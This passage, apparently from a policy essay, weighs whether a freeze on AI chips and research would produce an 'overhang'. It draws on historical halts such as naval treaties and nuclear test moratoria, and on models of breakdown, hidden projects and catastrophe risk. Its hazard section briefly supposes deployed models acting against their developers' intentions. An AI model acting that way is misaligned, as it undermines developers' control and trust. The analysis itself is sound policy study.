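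Heninger thinks examples are lacking mainly because bans rarely end completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists agreed to halt experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. He also cites a study of close state referendums, which found that about 40 per cent of the policies were still in force a century later.

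This explains why officials seldom release an overhang on purpose. It is much less reassuring about a breakdown, because when a government withdraws openly, all the restrictions on its own companies can disappear at once. Heninger's other explanations, that investors and talented people leave a banned field and that demand for its inputs falls, apply however the ban ends.

A reader at AI Impacts objected that AI may depend more on compute than on its own research, which also limits the survey. Few technologies have an input that matters so much and improves so fast, so a search through ordinary products would find few overhangs even if AI were unusually prone to them. The survey doesn't provide a rate either, because Heninger doesn't count how many of his several hundred graphs contain a pause imposed from outside. If only a handful do, a single partial exception is not so rare.

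Readers proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as another candidate. Treaties limited warship building until 1936, and in the Second World War the United States built only 10 battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. One reader counted each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one and calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold.

Heninger then examined the total tonnage of the great powers' navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other country. A specialist in naval history convinced him that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use, since some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also pointed out that America built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan. Without treaties or a war, it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945. Heninger concluded that a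 navy's tonnage mostly reflects how much its government chooses to spend.

Battleships and the factories that supplied them are more informative than total tonnage. For this case and the three below, it helps to ask what stopped, what kept improving, what decayed, and how fast progress was afterwards.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After a ten-week conference, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, agreeing to lay down no battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. New ships could displace no more than 35,000 tons. According to the US Navy's history of the treaty, voters in the first four countries were tired of paying for armaments. A second treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. Britain, which had laid down about four battleships or battlecruisers a year in the decade before the First World War, laid down none from 1923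 to 1936.

Other naval work continued. The treaty did not restrict ships under 10,000 tons, a gap that Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls its most notable, and the main navies built large cruisers up to that size. The United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Engineers developed lighter and more powerful engines, better aircraft and eventually radar. The treaties also allowed design work, so naval architects kept designing battleships that navies were not yet allowed to build.

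Those designs were ready when the halt ended. Japan had given two years' notice in 1934, and Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired. The previous October, the Manawatu Standard's *New Battleships* (1936) had reported that the British government was ordering 20,000 tons of armour for them, at a cost of £6 million.

The new ships were much better than the old ones. America's last battleships before the halt could reach 21 knots. The first ones after it, which entered service in 1941, reached about 28, and two classes later they reached 33. Japan started a ship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit, with 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. Designers were able to skip the battleships that navies would have built in the late 1920s and early 1930s, partly because engines had kept improving on cruisers and other ships. Nobody can say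 whether this brought battleships back to their old trend, because no single measure captures how good a battleship is.

The factories fared worse than the designs. Battleships need thick armour and heavy gun mountings (the rotating machinery that aims the guns and feeds them shells), and neither has much of a civilian market. In November 1926, a member of Parliament pointed out that Britain had five armour plants and that one could supply all the cruisers allowed until 1931 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1926). The Admiralty, which ran the navy, wanted to keep all five and their technical staff. In another exchange a week later, its minister explained that each manufacturer received a share of the orders at prices that reflected the high cost of making small quantities (Hansard, 1926). When a member complained about the expense the following spring, the minister replied that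 the country was fortunate to keep such an important plant on these terms (Hansard, 1927).

These orders paid companies to stay in practice, but they could not sustain the whole industry. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) blames the lack of naval contracts for the severe financial difficulties of Scotland's warship builders. One of the largest, Beardmore's, did not survive as a shipbuilder. A merger and the closure of a competitor left Vickers-Armstrongs with a near-monopoly on the largest gun mountings. According to the official history *Factories and Plant*, the armament industry of 1935 was a "mere shadow" of what it had been in 1914. It was doubtful whether the remaining firms had preserved even the basic technical knowledge.

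These losses soon hampered rearmament. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, describes shortages of skilled workers and plant by 1937, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour plate. According to the enthusiasts' website Navy General Board, the time needed to make heavy guns was also the practical limit on building more battleships in 1936 and 1937. Britain had to buy some of its armour from Czechoslovakia.

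Britain did have one overhang, a set of four twin 15-inch gun mountings left over from older ships. It used them for HMS *Vanguard*, which it laid down in 1941 and finished in 1946, after the war. The stored mountings removed one bottleneck, but Britain still had to build the rest of the ship.

HMS *King George V*, the first of the new battleships, took almost four years to build, compared with a little over two years for HMS *Queen Elizabeth* before the First World War. The newer ship was larger and more complicated, so lost skill explains only part of the difference. Its sister ship, HMS *Prince of Wales*, still had civilian workers on board to fix its gun mountings when it fought the *Bismarck* in May 1941, and several of its guns failed during the battle.

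A shortage of money also held the navy back. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, shows annual spending on naval equipment rising from £20.9 million to £82.9 million in five years. The Treasury still refused to pay for the larger fleet the Admiralty wanted, but by the end of 1938 the navy had 545,000 tons of ships under construction, more than a quarter of its existing effective tonnage. In *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, Maiolo (2014) considers the decline of the interwar navy a myth and emphasises the Admiralty's efforts to hamper its rivals. Both accounts can be right, since a navy can keep its lead over others while the industry that supplies it shrinks.

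*Early Replacement* also shows how quickly a neglected industry can take on workers. No treaty had stopped aircraft production, but the companies had received few orders for years. In September 1938 they employed about 60,000 people and needed some 180,000 to complete the government's programme on time. They could absorb only about 8 per cent more workers a month, so tripling the workforce would take 14 months. To get round this limit, the Air Ministry had them subcontract at least 35 per cent of the outstanding work to engineering firms in other trades. Monthly deliveries rose from about 200 in the middle of 1938 to 681 the following June. Chipmakers could not easily do the same, because hardly any outside firms could run part of a leading-edge process.

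In 1937 Britain laid down five battleships, roughly as many as it used to lay down in a year, and each took longer to build than earlier battleships had. This pattern of production resembles the resumption model, although the designs had advanced.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. President Eisenhower had offered to halt for one year if the Soviet Union did the same, and he later extended the offer to the end of 1959, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* recounts. No formal promise covered the next 20 months, but none of the three tested until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961.

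While test explosions were halted, the laboratories kept designing weapons, and by May 1961 Los Alamos had five devices ready to test. The best account of this period is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), by William Ogle, who led the laboratory's test division. It describes how a panel of scientists told President Kennedy in August 1961 that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret but that there was no evidence it had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing.

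The Soviet Union then set off 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, and one was the largest in history. Most of the experts cited in Time's *The Atom* believed this pace required at least a year of preparation. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that Soviet scientists had greatly increased the explosive power they could get from a given weight, which matters for missiles.

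America's readiness varied widely by type of test. It carried out an underground test in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Research on nuclear rockets, the civil use of nuclear explosives, and the detection of earthquakes and explosions had kept staff and contractors busy there and had paid for eight or ten usable underground sites. But in August the Atomic Energy Commission's chief of military applications had warned that only about four tests could go ahead with good measurements. Suppliers promised cable in one to three months and delivered it one to four months late.

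Tests in the atmosphere took much longer to resume. The United States had disbanded its organisation for overseas testing and largely dismantled its sites in the Pacific, and it did not start testing there until April 1962. One high-altitude test, called Bluegill, succeeded only on its fourth attempt that October, after tracking and rocket failures. Some of this trouble came from the experiments themselves, which were more ambitious than anything tried before the halt.

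The number of tests shows roughly how far each country caught up. By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States averaged about 55 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, and the Soviet Union 25. At those rates, they would have carried out about 150 and 70 tests during the 34-month halt. From September 1961 to the end of 1962, the Soviet Union carried out 138 tests, about 105 more than its old rate implied, so it more than made up the shortfall in 16 months. The United States carried out 106, enough above its old rate to make up only about a fifth of its shortfall. The comparison is crude, partly because both countries had hurried to test before the halt began.

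The number of explosions is also an imperfect measure of progress. Underground tests after 1962 revealed faults in several weapon systems, although most of the American weapons tested in the Pacific that year had worked well. Four of Ogle's colleagues, who wrote the epilogue to his book after he died, therefore warn against concluding from the Pacific results that designers had hardly needed tests. During the halt, designers had accumulated designs with mistakes that nobody could find without testing. AI researchers who had worked for years under a limit on large training runs would have a similar problem.

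The epilogue also describes how an attempt to stay ready to resume nuclear testing lapsed. In 1963 a treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, and the American military insisted on being able to resume the banned tests quickly. The Air Force maintained special aircraft and rehearsed with laboratory staff. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, money went elsewhere, equipment became obsolete and experienced people left. The programme had effectively ended by 1975. A government that planned to keep chip or AI teams on standby through a long freeze might find it just as hard to keep funding them.

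Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a burst after a halt. The halt had lasted less than three years, and design work had never stopped. The burst came from the country that had prepared for it. The country that had dismantled its overseas test organisation was much slower to resume overseas testing.

### The revival of neural networks

Neural networks, the type of program behind nearly all modern AI, were unpopular with researchers for years while the chips they needed kept improving. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the standard method of training them in 1986, and in the 1990s banks used a neural network to read cheques. Many researchers then moved to other methods, which worked better on the computers and small datasets of the time.

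Meanwhile, video game players were paying for better graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. This also suits neural networks. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported that a graphics chip could train one kind of network up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In the terms of the overhang debate, this unused speed in ordinary gaming computers was an overhang.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million images in five or six days, using two graphics chips made for gamers. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen by only about two percentage points in 2011. By 2015 the winning rate was below 4 per cent.

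AlexNet's training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A desktop processor from 2000 that performed a billion operations a second would have needed about 16 years. If governments had frozen chips in 2000, researchers would still have had the basic ideas, but they could not have used them to train a network like AlexNet. They also needed a large set of labelled photographs, which became available only in 2009. The revival drew on two of the overhangs Bostrom later described, hardware and content.

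Unlike the burst in land speed records, this one continued, because success attracted money. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimates that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward. Developers could at first achieve this faster growth by moving to chips that already existed, but later they had to buy more and more new ones.

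Neglect differs from a ban in three ways. The few researchers who still believed in neural networks were free to work on them, so they stayed in practice and taught students. The chips had another large market, whereas a ban on AI today would remove the main reason to make AI chips. Nobody knew how large the overhang was, but under a ban on large training runs, every government would know that the stockpiled chips were valuable, and some would prepare to use them.

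The last difference makes a ban more dangerous than neglect, because companies could start using the chips on the first day instead of waiting for a few researchers to prove the idea. The other two mean that a ban would probably leave fewer chips and fewer people ready to use them. The revival followed a halt in which chips kept improving, so it is not an example of a sudden recovery after chips themselves have stopped improving.

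### Recovery after war

The best evidence for a return to an old trend comes from places that recovered from war. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studied the populations of 114 Japanese cities to find out whether wartime bombing permanently changed a city's size. American bombers had attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half the buildings in them. Farmer and Lafond asked a similar question about disturbances to the cost of technologies.

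Davis and Weinstein found that Japanese cities recovered almost all the growth they had lost in the war, typically within 15 years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its pre-war trend by about 1975.

Research on how Japan's cities recovered from wartime bombing measured each city's size relative to other cities. Osaka can regain its share of Japan's population whether the country as a whole is ahead of its old trend or far behind it. For the chip industry, this suggests that the places that led before a freeze would probably lead again afterwards, if their universities, suppliers and infrastructure were still there. It gives little indication of how soon they would reach the next process node.

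Ferenc Jánossy, a Hungarian economist, argued in his 1966 book on the end of the economic miracle that the skills of a country's workers determine how much it can produce in the long run. War destroys machines and disrupts trade, but most of the skills survive. Output can therefore grow unusually fast after a war. This fast growth continues past the pre-war level until output reaches what workers' skills can support, which has risen in the meantime.

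Suppose output normally grows by 2 per cent a year and a war leaves it at half its trend level. If catch-up growth is then limited to 8 per cent a year, roughly West Germany's rate in the 1950s, output growing at that limit returns to the trend in about 12 years.

Jánossy's theory doesn't explain the whole post-war boom. Japan and much of western Europe kept growing quickly until the early 1970s, by which time their output was well above any pre-war trend. One reason is that their companies could adopt American technology, which had continued to advance during the war. In a worldwide freeze, no country would keep advancing, so the others would have no newer technology to adopt afterwards.

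A freeze also differs from a war in that it leaves factories standing but stops engineers from practising some of their skills. People who rebuild a bombed factory already know how to make its products, but chipmakers after a freeze would have to develop nodes that nobody had ever made. Jánossy's argument therefore applies best to replacing lost capacity. If a freeze had closed factories that made existing chips, and their staff were still available, output could recover quickly.

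### What these cases can show about chips and AI

| Halt | What stopped | What kept improving | What decayed | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, 1939–63 | Nearly all new records | Jet engines | Little evidence | Very fast for two years, but short of the old trend |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Most new construction | Designs, engines, aircraft | Armour and gun factories, skilled labour | Much better ships, at about the old rate in Britain but with longer building times |
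| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Test explosions | Weapon designs, underground sites | America's overseas test organisation | A Soviet burst within days, and a slower American return |
| Neural networks, 1990s–2012 | Most researchers' interest, but nothing by law | Graphics chips, data | Little, since a few groups continued | Fast and lasting |
| Recovery after 1945 | Normal production and city growth | Skills, foreign technology | Buildings, machines, trade | Fast for a decade or more |

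The speed of recovery depended heavily on what people could still improve during the halt. Graphics chips, jet engines and bomb designs advanced during the halts, and progress was fast once people could use them. The British armour and gun industry shrank during its halt and then became a bottleneck. This fits the distinction between an overhang and unrealised progress. The neural network and land speed cases therefore support worries about pausing AI research while chips keep improving, but give much less reason to expect a jump after a freeze on both.

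Battleship building is probably the best comparison for chip manufacturing. Both need expensive, specialised plants with few alternative customers, and the naval treaties lasted about as long as the freezes some people now propose. The comparison suggests that after a freeze collapsed, designers could skip some steps, but manufacturers would struggle to build the designs. However, the treaties let ship designers keep working, and MIRI's draft would not allow chip designers to do so. Britain's difficulties also came from both lost skills and a shortage of money, and no one can separate their effects precisely.

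The halt in nuclear testing was more like a limit on large training runs than a freeze on chips, because laboratories kept working but could not test their designs at full scale. It is a poor guide to a chip freeze because neither superpower had to invent a new generation of manufacturing equipment before it could resume testing, and a halt of less than three years gave people little time to forget what they knew.

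These cases can't be used to estimate the probability that progress would catch up. There are only a few, and they are well known because something dramatic followed, so rapid recoveries are easier to notice than fields that never recovered. How abrupt a recovery looks also depends partly on the dates chosen. The neural network revival looks less abrupt if it starts with the first experiments on graphics chips, several years before AlexNet. Rearmament and the Cold War also explain much of the speed in the two military cases. Rival governments might spend just as freely if a freeze on chips or AI research collapsed because they no longer trusted each other, but they might not if the rules weakened slowly.

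None of these halts covered both a technology and its most important input worldwide for ten years. The closest historical evidence on a full freeze of chips and AI research therefore comes from parts of different cases, and combining them may not accurately show what such a freeze would do.

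## The order of events when a freeze breaks down

After a freeze breaks down, companies can put existing chips to new uses within days. Training a large model takes months, building data centres and reviving factories take years, and developing new process nodes takes even longer. How suddenly AI improves depends on which of these steps the freeze left undone.

### How long each step takes

Companies that run their own data centres could almost immediately move chips to their researchers and load any finished model that the authorities had locked away. Forethought expects banned methods to come into use just as fast. That is plausible for methods that change how a finished model works, for example by dividing a task among many copies of it, but a method that changes how a model learns has no effect until someone trains a model with it.

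The length of a training run depends on the number of chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest runs today, and almost ten months for a run ten times as large. Developers then need more time for reinforcement learning and testing. If they also trained models of intermediate sizes for practice, a thousandfold increase would require three successive runs, which could take most of a year even with plenty of chips.

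Additional chips need buildings and power. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them through satellite images and permits. These sites are being built during a boom, when builders and suppliers have recent experience, so the first new sites after a long chip freeze might take longer.

An idle chip factory would need at least three months to deliver anything, because a wafer takes that long to pass through it, and many of the first chips would be defective. Full recovery would probably take years. On Benkard's estimate of forgetting, an aircraft maker would need nearly five years to regain 90 per cent of its experience after a ten-year halt. Rapidus had to build a factory and learn a new process, and even if it keeps to its schedule, it will reach mass production more than five years after its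 founding. An experienced chipmaker reopening a factory is not closely comparable to either and could recover faster.

New process nodes come last. Chipmakers have introduced one every two or three years, so developing four missed nodes would take about ten years at the old pace, or about four years at the speed of Rapidus, which can learn from suppliers and rivals.

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the durations. For example, factories can start rebuilding on the day researchers get their chips back.

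### Where a jump is possible

| Time after breakdown | Freeze on AI development only | Freeze on chips only | Freeze on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | A large stock of newer chips moves into AI research, along with shelved methods. | Little changes, because developers already use the chips and methods they have. | Old chips move into AI research, along with methods published before the freeze. |
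| Months | Developers train models with far more compute than before the freeze. | Training continues much as before. | Developers train the largest models that the old chips allow. |
| One to five years | Factories, which never stopped, keep adding chips. | Factories make more chips of existing designs, and methods that need scale begin to pay off. | Factories make more chips of existing designs, and researchers look for the methods they missed. |
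| Longer | Chips keep improving, though perhaps from below their old trend. | New process nodes arrive one after another. | New process nodes arrive one after another. |

A freeze on AI development alone leaves the most room for an abrupt jump, because everything needed for the first two steps accumulates during the freeze. After a freeze on chips alone, progress would speed up over years as factories delivered more hardware. Capability might already be high by then, since software would have improved throughout the freeze, but the breakdown itself would cause little sudden progress.

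A freeze on both could still end with a jump. Its size would depend on how many chips companies owned rather than on how long the freeze had lasted. Under the limit in MIRI's draft, the first large training run after a breakdown could be 100 times the legal size and still only match today's largest runs. Companies could perhaps go another 100 times higher by pooling their chips. After that, they would have to wait for factories to make more. The jump would be larger if factories had kept making existing chip designs during the freeze.

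The slow return of chips also offers little protection against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. A freeze on both chips and research would not speed up such an explosion, because neither would have improved during the freeze. But if AI systems were capable enough to start one when the freeze began, they still would be when it ended.

### Why rivals would recover at different speeds

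These timelines describe the world as a whole, and individual countries would recover faster or slower. In the first weeks, the advantage would go to whoever held the most chips, which today means American companies. Over the following months, experienced staff would matter more, and a country that had exempted some large training runs from the freeze, or carried them out secretly, would have staff with recent practice. After a year or two, the advantage would shift to countries with working chip factories or reliable access to them.

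That access would depend on politics. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests. They would bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees, and could decide whom to supply first after a breakdown. China's own supply chain is weaker, but China could restart it without anyone's permission.

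A small difference in starting dates can produce a large gap. Suppose two countries were level when a freeze on chips and AI research began, and both progress at three times the normal speed after it ends. If one starts six months earlier, it will be 18 months of normal progress ahead when the other starts. AI everywhere could still be years behind its old trend, but a government deciding whether to honour an agreement is likely to worry more about its rival's position than about the world average.

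### Estimates of breakdown and hidden projects

The AI Futures Project published supplements to Plan A on how its deal might decline and on covert projects. It estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or degrade significantly within ten years. Friedman puts the figure at roughly 48 per cent, and adds that individual authors see only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of Plan A happening. The 50 per cent therefore applies to a deal that governments have already made.

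The record of past arms control agreements is part of the case for expecting a freeze to break down. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Together they lasted a few decades, but the arrangement was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

If the risk is the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of failure over ten years means a chance of about 7 per cent in any one year, 29 per cent over five years and 75 per cent over twenty. About one deal in eight would fail within two years, and one in eight would survive for thirty, so these precedents lie near opposite ends of the range. They are compatible with the estimate but do little to confirm it.

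Broader evidence from arms control is discouraging. Over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties (Messmer 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*) and let others expire. But a typical arms treaty may be a poor comparison for a closely inspected AI freeze, because researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Inspectors would probably make an AI freeze more durable, but the commercial value of AI would make it less so. The 50 per cent figure is best read as an informed judgement.

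The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent hidden Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. It thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely. The estimate depends on how completely inspectors could account for existing chips. Most are in data centres that are hard to miss, and the manufacturers' customer records help to locate the rest. Astral Codex Ten uses a less optimistic figure of 1.5 per cent of existing chips left untraced.

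In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, someone writing for the Plan A project estimates that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. According to the Plan A project's model of AI progress, a hidden project with that much compute would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. One of the plan's authors estimates the overall risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force a response, at around 20 per cent. That author considers a breakdown of the deal the bigger danger, mainly because it is more likely.

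Gan's exponent of 0.5 gives a rough idea of the lead a hidden project might gain. With a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, the project would work at about 18 per cent of that company's speed before the freeze. Ten years of secret research would equal slightly less than two years at the company, or about one year with Forethought's exponent of 0.7. The project could do better if its own AI systems sped up the research.

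If a freeze covers both chips and research, a lead of one or two years could put the hidden project ahead of the rest of the world on the day the freeze breaks down.

### Gan's model of a two-country pause

Under Gan's assumptions, a pause between two rivals stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. That figure comes from an example in which a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for three years but continue safety research. The freeze doesn't cover compute, which doubles every six months.

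If the follower cheats, its speed is

own research + 0.106 × gap,

where the gap is the difference in capability. The second term stands for diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap narrows. The follower then depends on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that stands still, even though it started only six months behind.

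The follower's own research gets faster as compute grows, so it catches up sooner if it cheats later:

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months needed to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter cheating, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% |

Gan derives the last column from what each outcome is worth to a government. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If the leader detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of detection before the follower catches up is at least

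(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

At the start, inspectors have 12 months to reach that 32 per cent. As that time shrinks, they have to detect cheating at a higher monthly rate, which costs more. Each government gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperation and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 achieves a detection rate of 5.6 per cent a month. That rate is too low once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. From then on the agreement isn't worth its cost, although neither country's AI has improved.

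Other assumptions change that date considerably. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. The date is the same if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, so the agreement can be supportable even though a cheat could succeed about two times in three. A government that could not tolerate those odds would need much more monitoring.

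In the model, passing the frozen leader is also assumed to be decisive. But in the same example, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance militarily. Gan also says that the values given to the outcomes aren't based on evidence, so month 18.9 illustrates how such an agreement could weaken but doesn't predict when one would.

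### If compute is frozen too

Gan doesn't model a freeze on compute, so its effect has to be inferred from the equations. The follower's catch-up time falls during the pause only because compute grows. With compute held constant, Gan's equation for the follower gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, whether the follower starts cheating on the first day or after five years. That is well above the critical 6.9 months, so this particular pressure on the agreement would disappear.

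If factories kept making existing designs, the pressure would build slowly. By the same calculation, compute would have to grow about 14-fold before the catch-up time fell to 6.9 months. If factories repeated their recent output each year, that would take more than 20 years, compared with 19 months in Gan's example.

This inference is a good argument for including chips in a freeze, but it covers only one cause of breakdown. Gan holds the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring constant, but new leaders could change both. Secret improvements in algorithms would also shorten the catch-up time, much as more compute would.

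### Whether an overhang makes breakdown likelier

A government may break an agreement simply because it fears being second, and a large compute overhang strengthens that fear. Friedman sees a related danger in Plan A's deliberately exposed data centres. A country that expected to lose its data centres might use them first, or attack the other side's during a false alarm.

Judging by Gan's model, governments may have trouble keeping an agreement if they consider a race either too dangerous to enter or not dangerous enough to avoid. When Gan simulates both countries racing at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, and a leader that discovers cheating does better to keep waiting than to join in. Its threat to restart isn't credible, so monitoring deters nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, the race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can then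 be sustained until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28 per cent, the threat works from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Leaving no overhang has a political drawback. Plan A's designers think a complete shutdown would be unstable, and Mowshowitz describes their view that a deal has to keep making progress and give people some kind of benefit. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as expecting that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Thomas Larsen, one of the designers, accepts that building more data centres is wise only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, inspectors can verify what the data centres do, and both sides can rely on the compute being destroyed if the deal fails.

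An overhang makes governments more afraid of each other, while a freeze that leaves no overhang may make them less willing to keep giving up the benefits of AI. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Fear is probably the more dangerous cause of a breakdown, because a government could act on it within days of a false report. Impatience for those benefits would usually show up in budgets, elections and demands for exemptions before a breakdown, giving other countries some warning.

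### Sudden collapse and gradually raised limits

Officials who remain in control can release the same chips over several years. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A works this way before its full pause, with the United States and China raising a limit on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest chip owners could carry out runs of 10²⁸. If officials raise the limit tenfold each year, developers reach 10²⁸ after four years. Researchers get a year to study each new generation of models, and officials can stop raising the limit if a model behaves badly. Developers also get practice at intermediate sizes. After a sudden collapse, a frightened company might skip those sizes and attempt the largest run it could. Without the practice, it would probably waste some of its compute, but nobody would have studied the models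 in between. If the rules eroded slowly instead, nobody would decide whether the next step was safe.

Raising a shared limit can favor the country with more chips. Suppose one country can perform runs of 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP and another can perform runs of 10²⁸. A limit of 10²⁶ holds both to the same level, but if officials raise it to 10²⁷, the weaker country can't use the whole increase and the stronger one pulls ahead. The weaker country could foresee this and refuse to raise the limit, or leave the agreement while the two are still level. A schedule for raising the limit gradually may therefore have to include some sharing of compute or models.

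A fixed date for lifting a pause can also discourage cheating. In Gan's three-year example, a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 can't catch up before the leader is free to restart, and the agreement is vulnerable only between months 18.9 and 31.8. The same figures imply that a pause due to end by month 25 would have no vulnerable period, and Gan lists an earlier scheduled restart among the possible remedies. Governments could agree on a series of short pauses and raise the limit slightly after each. If compute kept growing, later pauses would have to be shorter because the follower would need less and less time to catch up.

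Friedman would also build up restrictions gradually. Countries would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, make concessions they could reverse, and agree on withdrawal periods. Such an agreement would restrain AI much less at first than MIRI's treaty or Plan A. But if one narrow obligation failed, the others could remain in force, and less unused compute would become available at once.

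## Whether faster progress afterwards cancels the time gained

AI might catch up quickly after a freeze collapses, and the freeze might still have been worth having. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two claims that critics of a pause often run together. One is that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than its length suggests. The other is that it makes a pause worse than no pause at all. Fast recovery of chips and algorithms is enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs several more premises:

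- Dangerous AI would not have arrived during the freeze years anyway.
- The rebound shortens the dangerous part of the climb, where time is most valuable.
- Researchers would have used that time to learn things they could not learn during the freeze, from models that were informative but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.
- The harm from going faster outweighs whatever people achieved while they waited.

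How much time a freeze gains depends on when dangerous AI would have arrived without it, and forecasts of that differ. Suppose a freeze on chips and AI research lasts ten years, and AI jumps back to its old trend on the day the freeze collapses. A system that was due in year two arrives in year ten, so people gain eight years despite the sudden jump. If the system was due in year 12, it still arrives on time and the freeze has not delayed it. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so on their forecast a freeze starting now would gain a lot of time. It would gain much less on a forecast that puts such systems 30 years away.

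The forum post also questions the assumption that people know where the danger begins. AI might, for example, gain one point of capability each year for ten years, or stand still for nine years and gain all ten points in the last. The gradual path gives researchers more time with strong models, which is an advantage if catastrophe becomes possible only at ten points. If it becomes possible at two points, the danger arrives in year two on the gradual path and in year ten on the delayed one.

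### Danger per month and danger per step

State hazard is the danger per month of having AI at a given level of capability. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it gets more chances to do so the longer people use it. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both ideas go back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that Bostrom wrote of "step risk", while Toby Ord prefers "transition risk".

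Adding up both kinds of danger over the whole climb gives the cumulative hazard, H:

H = sum over levels of (state hazard × months at that level) + sum over levels of (step hazard × capability gained).

The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). If people climb more slowly, they spend more months at each level and the first sum grows. The second sum stays the same because they take the same steps. So slowing down raises the probability of catastrophe unless people learn something from the extra time.

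Gan uses this accounting to ask what a pause would do if safety research achieved nothing during it or afterwards. In the scenario, the 18-month climb at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to H = 1.386, half from state hazard and half from step hazard. AI research then stops for 12 months at the start of the climb while compute keeps doubling every six months.

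Waiting adds only 0.028 to H, because the model in use is still weak, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. When research restarts, developers have more compute and, by Gan's equation for dates, finish the climb in 11.2 months. They spend less time with each of the stronger and more dangerous models, which lowers H by 0.201. Overall, H falls to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70.3 per cent.

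A later pause holds the world at a more dangerous level. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged, and one that begins after that raises it. The benefit of the early pause also depends on early models being much safer than later ones. If state hazard were the same at every level, the early pause would raise the risk, because the whole period would last 5.2 months longer.

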